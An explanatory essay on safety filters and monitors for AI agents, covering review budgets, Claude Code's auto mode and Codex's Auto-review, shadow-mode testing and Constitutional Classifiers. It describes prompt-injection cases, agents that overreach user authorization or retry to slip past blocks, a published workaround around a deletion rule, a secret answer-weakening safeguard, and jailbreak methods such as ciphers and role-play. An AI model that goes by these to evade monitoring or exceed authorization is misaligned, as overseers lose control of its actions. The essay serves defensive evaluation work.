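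Now suppose the developer has only five reviewers, each with six hours a day. Their 1,800 minutes are enough to review 360 flags, so the filter may flag at most 0.036% of actions. If it still caught 83 dangerous actions a day, only 277 flags could be false alarms, a false positive rate of about 0.028%. Auto mode's measured rate is fourteen times that. A developer who can't get the rate that low has to hire more reviewers, reduce the load in another way, or decide what happens to flags that nobody reviews.

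The number of minutes per flag should come from timing real reviews, because a low number chosen to fit the budget won't leave enough time for careful decisions. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt, and people approved 55% of the bad requests. When the screen also showed the user's original instructions and linked the relevant earlier steps to the pending action, the median rose to 33 seconds and unsafe approvals fell to 24%. With a plain log of the same facts in time order, the median was 39 seconds and unsafe approvals were 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organizing it was uncertain and could have been zero.

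Reviewers also miss some of the dangerous actions that the filter catches. Suppose that flagged actions run only if a reviewer approves them and that the filter flags 83 of 100 dangerous actions. Reviewers who refuse 76% of those 83, as people did with the organized screen, would stop 63. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would stop 11. A developer can estimate its own reviewers' catch rate by planting known dangerous cases in the queue. If the rate falls during the day, the budget is too high, even if reviewers clear the queue by evening.

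The budget is very different if users review their own agents' actions. A million actions make 5,000 sessions of 200 actions each, so 4,000 flags come to less than one per session. Users also know what they asked for, so they may need only half a minute per flag. But at the 8.5% false positive rate of auto mode's first stage alone, users would see about 17 false alarms per session, and asking them about every action would mean 200 prompts.

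Even rare approval requests can come at a bad time. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a study of posts by users of the agent OpenClaw, found that people accepted approval requests in principle but objected when the agent asked about a step they had already approved, or asked somewhere they couldn't answer. When an agent works overnight, its user may not be able to review anything until morning.

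### Fitting the flags into the budget

Grouping related cases lets a reviewer settle many with one decision. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes aside until the user reviews them together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less. Some effects can't be undone at a final review, such as an agent reading a password, so YoloFS still asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files. Reviewers can also miss one bad change in a large group, and 55% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.

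A standing rule is another way to decide many cases at once. Some of Yan's participants set rules in advance for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but these participants blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Having fewer prompts also did not make them more careful with the ones that remained. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, they had approved 133 when asked.

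A developer with room for 360 reviews a day could instead rank the 4,000 flags by likely damage and review the top 9%. *CORTEX* describes security systems that close harmless alerts automatically and rank or escalate the rest, with substantial reported savings in work. But nobody would review the other 91% of flags, and a dangerous action can look minor. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a ranking based on the final action alone would probably put this request near the bottom.

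Random sampling avoids this bias but offers little protection. If reviewers examine 360 of the 4,000 flags at random, they will see about seven of the 83 dangerous actions. From that sample, the developer can estimate that between 1% and 4% of all flags are correct, but they need another way to block the other 76 or so dangerous actions. A developer who ranks flags can set aside part of the review budget for a random sample of the low-ranked ones, to see what the ranking misses.

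A second automated check, like the slower stage of auto mode, can remove most false alarms before anyone sees them, but it also wrongly clears some dangerous actions, which then never reach a reviewer. *Shall We Approve?* suggests that a second check helps most when it has information the first one lacked. The paper tested a model on dangerous tasks and on harmless tasks built to resemble them. Without a report of each command's observed effects, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless commands and 84.3% of the harmful ones. These results come from the paper's own system, on tasks that suit it. A second check that reads the same text as the first is more likely to repeat its mistakes.

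Asking people to approve a plan replaces many small decisions with one that they seem to take more seriously. OpenClaw users were likewise happiest with checks before or after a run. But approving a plan mainly guards against an agent heading in the wrong direction. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or was going the wrong way, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A plan also can't cover what the agent improvises later. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but a plan written beforehand would probably not have mentioned publishing the report there.

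## Choosing what happens when the filter fires

People can review only a small share of the flags from a filter that fires often, so the developer must decide what happens to the rest. At the same error rates, a filter can be barely noticeable or unbearable depending on how it responds to a flag. The table lists the main responses from mildest to harshest.

| Response | What a false positive costs | What a false negative costs |
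| --- | --- | --- |
| Log the action | A reviewer's time, if anyone reads the entry | The record that would have helped someone investigate |
| Warn the agent | The agent distrusts harmless content or drops a useful step | The agent acts without the warning |
| Ask the user | An interruption, or a stalled job if the user is away | The user loses the chance to refuse |
| Block the action and let the agent continue | A retry, a longer route, or sometimes a failed task | The full damage from the action |
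| Fall back to a weaker model | A worse answer, possibly for the rest of the conversation | The stronger model gives dangerous help |
| End the session | The unfinished work | The agent carries on and may do more harm |

If the filter misses a harmful action, the action goes ahead whichever response the developer chose. The loss depends on how much that response would have prevented had the filter flagged the action. If the filter only logs, the action would have run anyway, so only the log entry is lost.

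### What the responses cost in practice

Auto mode, the filter in Claude Code, uses warnings in two places. When a web page or file looks like a prompt injection, the agent still receives the text, with a note to treat it as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. The filter also reviews the work of subagents, which the main agent starts to do parts of a task. If it flags something a subagent did, the main agent still receives the results, with a security warning at the top. Discarding the results would mean losing finished work to a single false positive, and it wouldn't undo anything the subagent had done. A warning works only if the agent heeds it, and an agent that an injection has already redirected may ignore it.

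Asking the user interrupts them and often produces a careless approval. Blocking avoids both problems if the agent can find another way to do the task. Davidovich and colleagues tested coding agents under fixed security restrictions and checked how often another way existed. Under the strictest policy, the benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 of the 89 tasks. The researchers wrote a permitted alternative for another 32, and the remaining seven had none. The agents often failed to find the alternatives. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution, and in few did it stop early. A false block can therefore lead to work that looks finished but isn't. These agents saw only ordinary system errors, though, and an agent that knows a filter has blocked it may cope better.

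When a filter fires, a fallback model can still give the user an answer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, explains that the company's apps send flagged requests to the latest Opus model, which is less capable, and notify the user. Developers who call Fable 5 from their own software get a refusal unless they have set up the fallback. A false positive can therefore give an app user a somewhat weaker answer, but cause the request to fail for a developer without the fallback.

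One early false positive can also leave a user on a weaker model for hours of work. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that the flagged text stays in the conversation, so sending it to Fable 5 again triggers another block. It advises developers to stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation. If several agents share a job, only the one that received the refusal switches. Anthropic covers some of the cost of these switches by not charging for the input of a request that it blocks before any output, and by discounting the input when the weaker model takes over.

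Falling back to a weaker model protects people only where that model is less able to do the harm. That is plausible when the harm is expert help with a weapon, but a weaker model is just as able to delete shared branches by mistake.

Ending the session is the harshest response, and Anthropic has moved away from it. At launch, Claude Code's auto mode ended a run after repeated denials if there was no user to ask. According to Anthropic's later documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, the blocked action still doesn't run in such cases, but the agent keeps working. This keeps a cluster of false positives from ending a long unattended job, but it also gives an agent that really is misbehaving more chances to find something the filter misses.

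### Why an agent can't simply have a spam folder

An e-mail filter can move a suspicious message to a spam folder, which protects the recipient and is easy to reverse. If the filter was wrong, the recipient spends some time looking through the folder and restores the message. But people forget to check the folder, and an urgent message may be useless by the time they do. Still, the developer can set a much lower threshold for moving messages to the folder than for deleting them.

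Many agent actions are harder to hold than an e-mail, which doesn't change while it waits and usually has nothing depending on it straight away. An agent often needs the result of one command to choose the next, so holding the command stops the work. The situation can also change in the meantime. If a filter holds the deletion of an old branch until evening, and a colleague adds new work to that branch in the afternoon, approving the same command destroys work that didn't exist when the agent proposed it.

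Missed detections are also harder to reverse with an agent than with a spam filter. A missed spam message usually sits in the inbox until someone deletes it, but nobody can take back a password that an agent has posted on a public website.

Some actions can wait for review. An agent can leave an e-mail as a draft or propose code changes for a colleague to merge, and Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS holds file changes for a final review. Claude Code has a partial equivalent for other actions, a "Recently denied" tab where the user can manually approve a blocked action for retry. By then, the files and servers the command was meant for may have changed, and the agent may have done the job another way.

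### How auto mode decides

In the example request to "clean up old branches", the agent first lists the branches on the server. A separate check scans that list for injected instructions before the agent receives it. The agent then proposes a command to delete several branches. This command isn't one of the exempt kinds, so it goes to the classifier.

The classifier is a language model. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and the default is now Sonnet 5. It receives the user's messages and the commands in the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything else the agent has written, along with the output of its tools. In this case the classifier would receive the request and the deletion command, but not the list of branches or any comment by the agent that they looked abandoned.

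Anthropic removes the agent's text from the classifier's input so that the text can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. An agent trying to finish its task might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, or that the branches were certainly its own. Anthropic also removes tool output, because attackers hide instructions there. If a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives the file, but it still receives the command that sends the passwords and can flag it regardless of what prompted it.

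Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Adding the agent's messages and the tool output made it worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user authorized. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic chose user messages plus tool calls as a compromise.

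The missing information itself causes some false positives. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. A later rule blocks certain sweeping deletions when the command identifies its target only through a variable whose value came from earlier tool output. The agent can get past this block by rerunning the command with the actual path written in. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few more facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the Claude Code software checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't have to rely on what the agent reports.

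The classifier then applies fixed rules. It checks the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, and finally what the user authorized. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized unless the user has said otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

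Subagents need an additional check. A subagent receives its task from the main agent in the place where a user's message would normally be, so everything it does to carry out that task would look authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task at handoff, when the classifier can still compare it with the user's own words.

### Two checks instead of one

Auto mode checks each action in up to two stages. In the first, a model gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions that pass this stage run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the same model reads the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Auto mode blocks the action only if the second stage also flags it.

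Anthropic tested both stages on the harmless and overeager actions from its employees' real sessions, and on synthetic attempts to send private data out, many of them disguised.

| | False positives, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

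The second check can only remove flags, because it never looks at an action that the first one passed. Let f₁ be the first check's false positive rate and m₁ its miss rate. Let f₂ be the share of mistaken flags that the second check upholds, and m₂ the share of correct flags that it wrongly clears. Then:

overall false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

overall miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

Anthropic's figures imply that the second check clears about 95% of the mistaken flags. It also wrongly clears about 11% of the correct flags on overeager actions and 4% of those on data leaks. This difference makes sense because most of the misses Anthropic examined were misjudgments of what the user had agreed to. When the classifier reasons carefully about consent, it can find a remark that sounds like approval, but a disguised upload of passwords is hard to excuse once detected. There were only 52 overeager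 actions, though, so the 11% represents five or six cases.

The arrangement also takes little compute. Only about one harmless action in 12 reaches the slow check, which uses careful reasoning, and the system can reuse most of its work from the first check because both read the same material.

### Sending the denial back to the agent

When both checks flag an action, Anthropic returns a denial to the agent in place of the command's output, with instructions to respect the boundary in good faith, look for a safer approach, and not try to get around the block. In the branch example, the agent might delete only the local branches or ask the user which ones to remove.

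At launch the agent also received the reason for the denial. In newer versions, most sessions return only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". Leaving out the reason gives a misbehaving agent less help in rewording its command, but it also gives a wrongly blocked agent less information to work with. Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of the two approaches.

If the filter denies three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and goes back to asking the user instead of relying on the agent to recover. It resumes once the user approves the action in question. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials but not the session total. The first limit catches an agent that keeps trying to get past the same block, and the second catches one that mixes such attempts with harmless commands.

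A limit on retries is necessary because each attempt is another chance for the filter to miss a dangerous action. If the filter misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. With 20 attempts, the chance is 98%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true chances are probably lower, but they come closer to these figures when the agent changes its approach with each attempt.

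False positives can also trigger the limits. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 examined actions to accumulate 20 false blocks on average, so few sessions would reach that number through false positives alone. At the 19.8% rate that Ji, Li and colleagues measured on ambiguous tasks, it would take about 100 actions. Users can't change either limit, so someone whose work the classifier often misjudges will keep returning to manual approval.

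### Auto-review in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar filter called Auto-review, but it examines fewer actions. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a second agent reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer denied seven. Codex then found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

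Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. If wrongly blocked actions are typical of these denials, a good share of false positives still lead to an interruption or an unfinished task, not just a single retry.

The reviewer in Codex gets more information than auto mode's classifier. It sees tool output and the progress updates that the agent shows the user, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, so it could confirm that job abc123 appeared in a list of the user's jobs. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written, and updates in which the agent may have argued for its own action.

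No published test isolates the effect of this difference. Anthropic commissioned a comparison from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which made 720 prompt-injection attempts on each combination of model and filter. None succeeded against the three Claude models using auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using Auto-review. Without the filters, the success rate averaged 0.09% for the Claude models and was 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the gap therefore came from the models, and Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

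The error rates are also hard to compare. Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that OpenAI staff had approved. The other 0.9% would all be false positives if the staff were always right, but people approve requests so readily that some of those denials were probably correct. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions, compared with 83% for auto mode, but OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones.

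After a denial, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue only in a materially safer way; otherwise it must stop and ask. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Because the ten-denial limit covers only recent reviews, occasional false positives don't add up over a long job as they do in auto mode.

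Users can override a denial in Codex, but only for that exact action and for one retry. The reviewer considers the user's approval when it checks the retry, but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Auto mode also has denials that users can't override from within it. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. These false positives take more effort to fix, which is reasonable if the harm is severe and people rarely have a legitimate need for the action.

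A developer must also decide what to do if the filter returns no result. Claude Code denies the action when its classifier returns none. OpenAI's Codex sends the agent a message explaining that a timeout is not evidence that the action was unsafe. Without that message, an agent might abandon a sound plan because a server was slow.

### Visible and hidden safeguards

All of the responses above except logging let the agent or the user find out that the filter has fired. Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026 with one safeguard that hid this. When it received requests about developing frontier models (the most advanced AI systems), such as help building training infrastructure, Fable 5 would answer them itself, but less effectively than it could, without telling the user.

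thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the original description. Anthropic would weaken the answers by changing the prompt, by steering the model's internal activity as it wrote, or by applying a small amount of extra training. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

The description was one paragraph in a 319-page document. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a backlash began within hours of the release. By the next day, Anthropic had decided to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologized and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The revised system card records the change on June 11. Flagged requests now fall back to an Opus model, as they do for Fable 5's other new filters.

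Anthropic had restricted these requests because it worried about helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a filter also works on people who ignore the terms. The separate argument for hiding the filter is that a hidden filter can be narrower. Each visible block shows people where the boundary is, and determined users can reword their requests until one gets through. The developer then has to widen the filter to catch the new wordings, which flags more harmless requests. Anthropic alluded to this problem when it announced the change, warning that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers to respond to new threats.

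The main objection was that users could no longer trust the answers. A user who receives a refusal can rephrase the request, use another model or complain, but one who receives a deliberately weakened answer may spend days looking for the fault in their own work. An agent may base many further steps on that answer. Once users know that a provider sometimes weakens answers in secret, they also have reason to suspect any poor answer, even when the filter didn't flag the request. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

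Secrecy also makes the filter harder to correct. Users can't report false positives they don't know about, so the developer loses one of its best sources of information on them. Anthropic's 0.03% is a flag rate, so it doesn't show how many of the flags would have been wrong. At that rate, 300 of every million requests would be flagged. If, hypothetically, 30 of those came from people building competing models, Anthropic would have secretly given worse answers to the other 270. A developer would need strong evidence of high precision to justify that, and developers rarely have it for a newly launched filter.

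Making the safeguard visible didn't satisfy every critic because some objected to the restriction itself. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* treats withholding the latest capabilities from AI research as a separate cause of the outrage. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was increasing its own power by using its best model for frontier research while hindering others. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visible fallback but would have preferred no restriction on this subject.

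A developer can reveal that a filter has fired without revealing exactly why. "Blocked by classifier" does this for agents, and the refusals Fable 5 sends to developers' software name a broad category such as "cyber". Attackers still learn that a request failed, but get less help working out the rule.

The company that built the application can also affect whether the user finds out about the switch. Bricken and colleagues explain that if Fable 5's filter blocks a streamed request before any output appears, the stream begins with the weaker model's answer. The response identifies the model that wrote it, but an application that displays only the text won't show users that the model changed.

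## Testing a filter in shadow mode

Once a developer has decided what a filter will do when it fires, they can run it in shadow mode, which records its decisions on live traffic without enforcing them. The developer learns how often the filter flags real traffic, and false alarms don't interrupt anyone.

### The procedure

1. Freeze one version of the filter, including its model, instructions, threshold and the information it receives.
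2. Set an end date, along with rules for discarding days on which something unrelated goes wrong.
3. Run the filter on live traffic without enforcement, giving it only what it would have before an action runs.
4. Record each decision with its score and the filter's version, plus enough context for someone to judge it later (which raises privacy problems of its own).
5. Have people label a sample of flagged and unflagged actions, without telling them which are which.
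6. Revise the filter, freeze the new version, and run it on fresh traffic.

If the filter changes partway through a run, the results combine two versions and don't accurately measure either. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter for agents in production in which each version is a configuration change that colleagues review separately from changes to the software that runs it. Operators can then revise the filter quickly without rebuilding the system around it.

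Setting the end date in advance matters because a developer who checks the results every day and stops when they look good will tend to stop during a lucky stretch. The end date also forces a decision about whether to enforce the filter, and the developer should write down the pass marks for that decision when setting the date.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) follows most of this procedure with a checker that looks for signs of fabricated content in a live agent system. On the first production run, the checker's rule for flagging repeated boilerplate misfired on a star-rating field that about ten sources repeated legitimately. With enforcement on, the false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule that day by making it distinguish repeated ratings from repeated descriptive sentences. The checker then flagged nothing during a 26-day shadow window, from June 30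 to July 25, 2026. The developers had registered the dates and the rules for excluding days before the window began.

The fix was made before the window began, so all 26 days apply to the corrected version. They are decent evidence that the checker won't raise daily false alarms, but almost no evidence of what it catches, since a checker that could never fire would have produced the same record. The evidence on detection comes from an offline test, in which the checker caught all six faults. It also raised no false alarms on the test's four harmless cases, either before or after the fix, so the test had not exposed the star-rating problem.

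### Log-only mode in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Some platforms have shadow mode built in. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, a gateway intercepts each tool call and checks it against the customer's policies, which are stored in a policy engine outside the agent's code. The feature had a log-only mode when it was previewed in December 2025. Kanno's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (2025) shows that the console advised customers to try this mode before enforcing anything. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release in March. Since June, policies have also been able to use classifiers, for instance to detect harmful content or exposure of sensitive information, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

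AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that customers can apply the log-only setting to one policy or to a whole engine. With the policy setting, the engine evaluates that policy on every request and logs the result, while still enforcing the other policies. With the engine setting, the engine enforces none of its policies, even those marked as active. A developer who wants to test one new filter should use the policy setting, because the engine setting would also switch off the protections already in place. New policies are active by default, so the developer has to select log-only mode when creating one.

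For a log-only policy, the service counts matches, which are requests the policy applied to, and decision flips, which are requests whose outcome the policy would have changed, given the policies already active. Suppose a new policy against deleting shared branches matches 50 requests, and an active policy already blocks 30 of them. The new policy then has 20 decision flips, meaning it would block 20 more requests.

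AWS calls the flip count the key signal for promotion, because a sustained zero means that enforcing the policy wouldn't block current traffic. The count is a good test for disruption, but a policy with no flips may also be useless. The engine compares each log-only policy only with the active ones, so if two log-only policies would block the same request, both record a flip, and adding their counts overstates how many requests would be blocked. The engine also sometimes fails to finish evaluating the log-only policies, and it reports this in a separate metric that the developer should check before trusting a zero.

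For classifiers that output a score, AWS recommends starting with a plausible threshold such as 0.7, collecting days or weeks of traffic, and choosing the final threshold from the results. A developer without labeled data can label a sample of requests that scored from 0.8 to 1.0, from 0.4 to 0.7 and from 0 to 0.2. These ranges leave out scores between 0.7 and 0.8, where the best threshold may well be, so it makes sense to also label cases on both sides of any threshold under consideration. The developer must also weight the results by each range's share of traffic. If 95% of traffic scores below 0.2 but only a third of the labeled cases do, the unweighted error rate in the sample will be far from the error rate in the traffic.

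A developer can also enforce part of a filter while testing the rest by creating two copies of a policy. One blocks requests that score above 0.95, and the other only logs those above 0.7. Because the engine takes active policies into account, the second copy's flips are the blocks that the lower threshold would add. Labeling a sample of those flips gives the number of extra false blocks for each extra correct block.

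### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented shadow run of a safety filter. The filter is meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It checks conversations instead of tool calls, but its developers also had to find out how much ordinary use it would disrupt.

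The filter has two stages. The first is a probe, a classifier that uses very little compute because it works from the model's internal activity as the model writes an answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, is run on both the request and the answer. The final score is a weighted sum, with 0.55 on the probe's score and 0.45 on the classifier's.

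Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used this setting for the earlier versions and for the experiments behind the final design, though they don't restate it for the version they deployed.

The final system then ran in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. A month of traffic to a widely used model is probably large enough to make sampling error negligible, but the paper doesn't give the number of queries, so outsiders can't check this or work out how many people the flags would have affected.

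The three earlier versions show why calibration on public data isn't enough. Their developers set the thresholds using the same 0.1% target, but on production traffic they refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%. Those rates were all below the target, whereas moving from a curated collection to real prompts multiplied the false alarms from the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested.

Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% measures something different from the 0.38% reported for the 2025 system, although they compare the two and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the difference an 87% drop. The 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* is the increase in refusals when the developers added the filter to a model that already refused some requests. That is about 19 more refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations, and Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*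 acknowledges that the increase was not statistically significant. That filter also covered only chemical weapons.

A fairer comparison uses the 0.073% that the new paper reports for its own rebuilt version of the older design. The new system's 0.05% is about a third lower. Its other gains were larger. It needed about 3.5% of the rebuilt version's computing overhead, and paid attackers found serious weaknesses in it at roughly a quarter of the rate.

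### Why a flag rate is not a false positive rate

Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, which makes it a flag rate. Some of those queries may really have been about weapons. In the notation of the earlier precision formula:

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

A flag rate of 0.05% means 500 flags per million queries. If all 500 are mistakes, the false positive rate is 0.05%. If 400 are correct (an invented figure), it is about 0.01%. When harmful queries are rare, the false positive rate therefore can't be much higher than the flag rate, and Anthropic's wording, if anything, makes the filter look worse than it is.

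Sometimes that ceiling is all a developer needs. If a filter flags only 0.05% of queries, few users will have trouble even if every flagged query is harmless. A very high rate can be just as informative. An early prototype of the 2025 filter refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which is enough to conclude without labels that most of the people refused weren't building weapons. Better training and thresholds later reduced the rate to 1.74% for a filter with the same rules.

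Except at extreme values, the flag rate is a poor guide to a filter's quality. A low rate is not enough, because a filter that flags nothing misses every attack. A falling rate could mean fewer false alarms, fewer attacks or more missed attacks. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged more production traffic than the two versions before it and was also harder to break. Without labels, there is no way to tell whether the extra flags were false alarms or attacks that the earlier versions had missed. An average over all traffic also hides that chemists and biologists get most of the false alarms.

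### How much a sample can establish

Labeling a sample of the traffic separates false positives from correct flags, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the false positive rate. If a filter has a false positive rate of p, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent harmless cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest plausible rate, which is about 3/n for large n (the "rule of three"). The table uses the exact formula for the results with no false positives and a standard confidence interval for the one with some.

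| Result | What it still allows, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| No false positives in 4 harmless cases | A false positive rate of up to 53% |
| No false positives in 1,000 harmless cases | A false positive rate of up to 0.3% |
| No false positives in 10,000 harmless cases | A false positive rate of up to 0.03% |
| 6 of 6 faults caught | A miss rate of up to 39% |
| 9 misses in 52 dangerous actions | A miss rate between 9% and 30% |

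A filter that produces no false positives on 10,000 harmless cases could still have a false positive rate of 0.03%, which would mean 300 false blocks a day at a million actions a day. In the hypothetical traffic described earlier, the rate would have to be about 0.008% for half the blocks to be correct. Showing that the filter had reached that rate would take about 37,500 harmless cases with no false positives.

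These figures hold only if the cases are independent. If the 10,000 actions came from only 50 sessions, it is safer to conclude that up to about 6% of sessions could contain a false alarm.

In Anthropic's test of auto mode on overeager actions, the filter missed 9 of 52, or 17%. Estimating that rate to within about five percentage points would take around 220 dangerous actions, and to within two points would take over 1,300. Small sets also make it hard to tell whether a revision helped. If a new version caught four of the nine missed actions and lost none of the others, the measured miss rate would fall from 17% to 10%. But if the revision had only changed the errors at random, four changes would still all go in the same direction, all better or all worse, one time in eight.

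### Checking what the filter let through

In shadow mode, a developer can usually measure the false positive rate well, because every false positive is a flagged action. In the invented traffic, the filter flags about 4,083 of a million actions a day. If a labeled sample shows that between 1% and 4% of the flags are correct, the false positive rate is between 0.39% and 0.40%, so uncertainty about precision hardly affects it.

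Misses are much harder to count because they are scattered among the roughly 996,000 actions the filter did not flag. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 of those at random and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged actions could be harmful, which is nearly 3,000. The filter caught 83 harmful actions, so its miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 97%.

The true number of misses in this example is 17, and a random sample of 1,000 actions would have less than a 2% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers would have to check about 161,000 actions, which would take over 13,000 hours at five minutes each.

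A labeling mistake can also distort the estimate. If one of the 1,000 checked actions is wrongly labeled harmful, that adds about 1,000 misses to the estimate for a day's traffic. A second person should check every apparent miss and a sample of the cases labeled harmless.

Labeling more of the actions that scored just below the threshold helps if the misses are concentrated there. Suppose, for illustration, that 20,000 of the unflagged actions are in that group and reviewers use 800 of their 1,000 labels on it. If they find eight harmful actions, they can estimate that the group contains about 200. But they have only 200 labels left for the other 976,000 actions. Even if they find no harmful actions there, the filter could still have missed nearly 15,000, more than before. This approach finds misses near the threshold efficiently, but makes reviewers much less likely to detect harm that the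 classifier doesn't recognize at all.

Developers therefore estimate the miss rate mainly from cases they already know to be dangerous, such as past incidents and planted tests. Shadow mode can add a few more, since the actions it allows sometimes cause damage that people notice and report. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, takes its flag rate from live traffic and its evidence on misses from about 1,700 hours of paid attacks.

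### What shadow mode cannot show

In shadow mode, the agent never receives a denial, so any session with a flagged action would have gone differently under enforcement. Suppose the filter flags the third action in a session. The agent runs it anyway and takes another 50 actions that depend on its result. Under enforcement, the agent might have retried, found a safer way or stopped, and the filter would have judged whatever it did next. The first flag in each session would have occurred under enforcement too, but any later flag may concern an action the agent would never have taken.

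This is a particular problem for responses that depend on repetition, such as auto mode's return to the user after three denials in a row. A developer can't forecast how often that will happen by counting consecutive flags in a shadow log, because the agent never had to react to a block. One way to estimate it is to copy a session into an isolated environment, return a denial at the flagged action and let the agent continue from there.

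Shadow mode also doesn't test whether the system blocks what the filter flags. During the bug bounty for the 2025 filter, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any question. *Constitutional Classifiers* traces this to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens (pieces of words) of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. In a shadow log, that flag would have counted as a success. Cunningham and colleagues also found that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end.

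Attackers have no reason to adapt to a filter that never refuses them, but they can adapt within days to one that does. In Anthropic's public demonstration of the 2025 filter in February 2025, anyone could try to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. The filter held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got through all eight questions, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of a nerve agent with "water".

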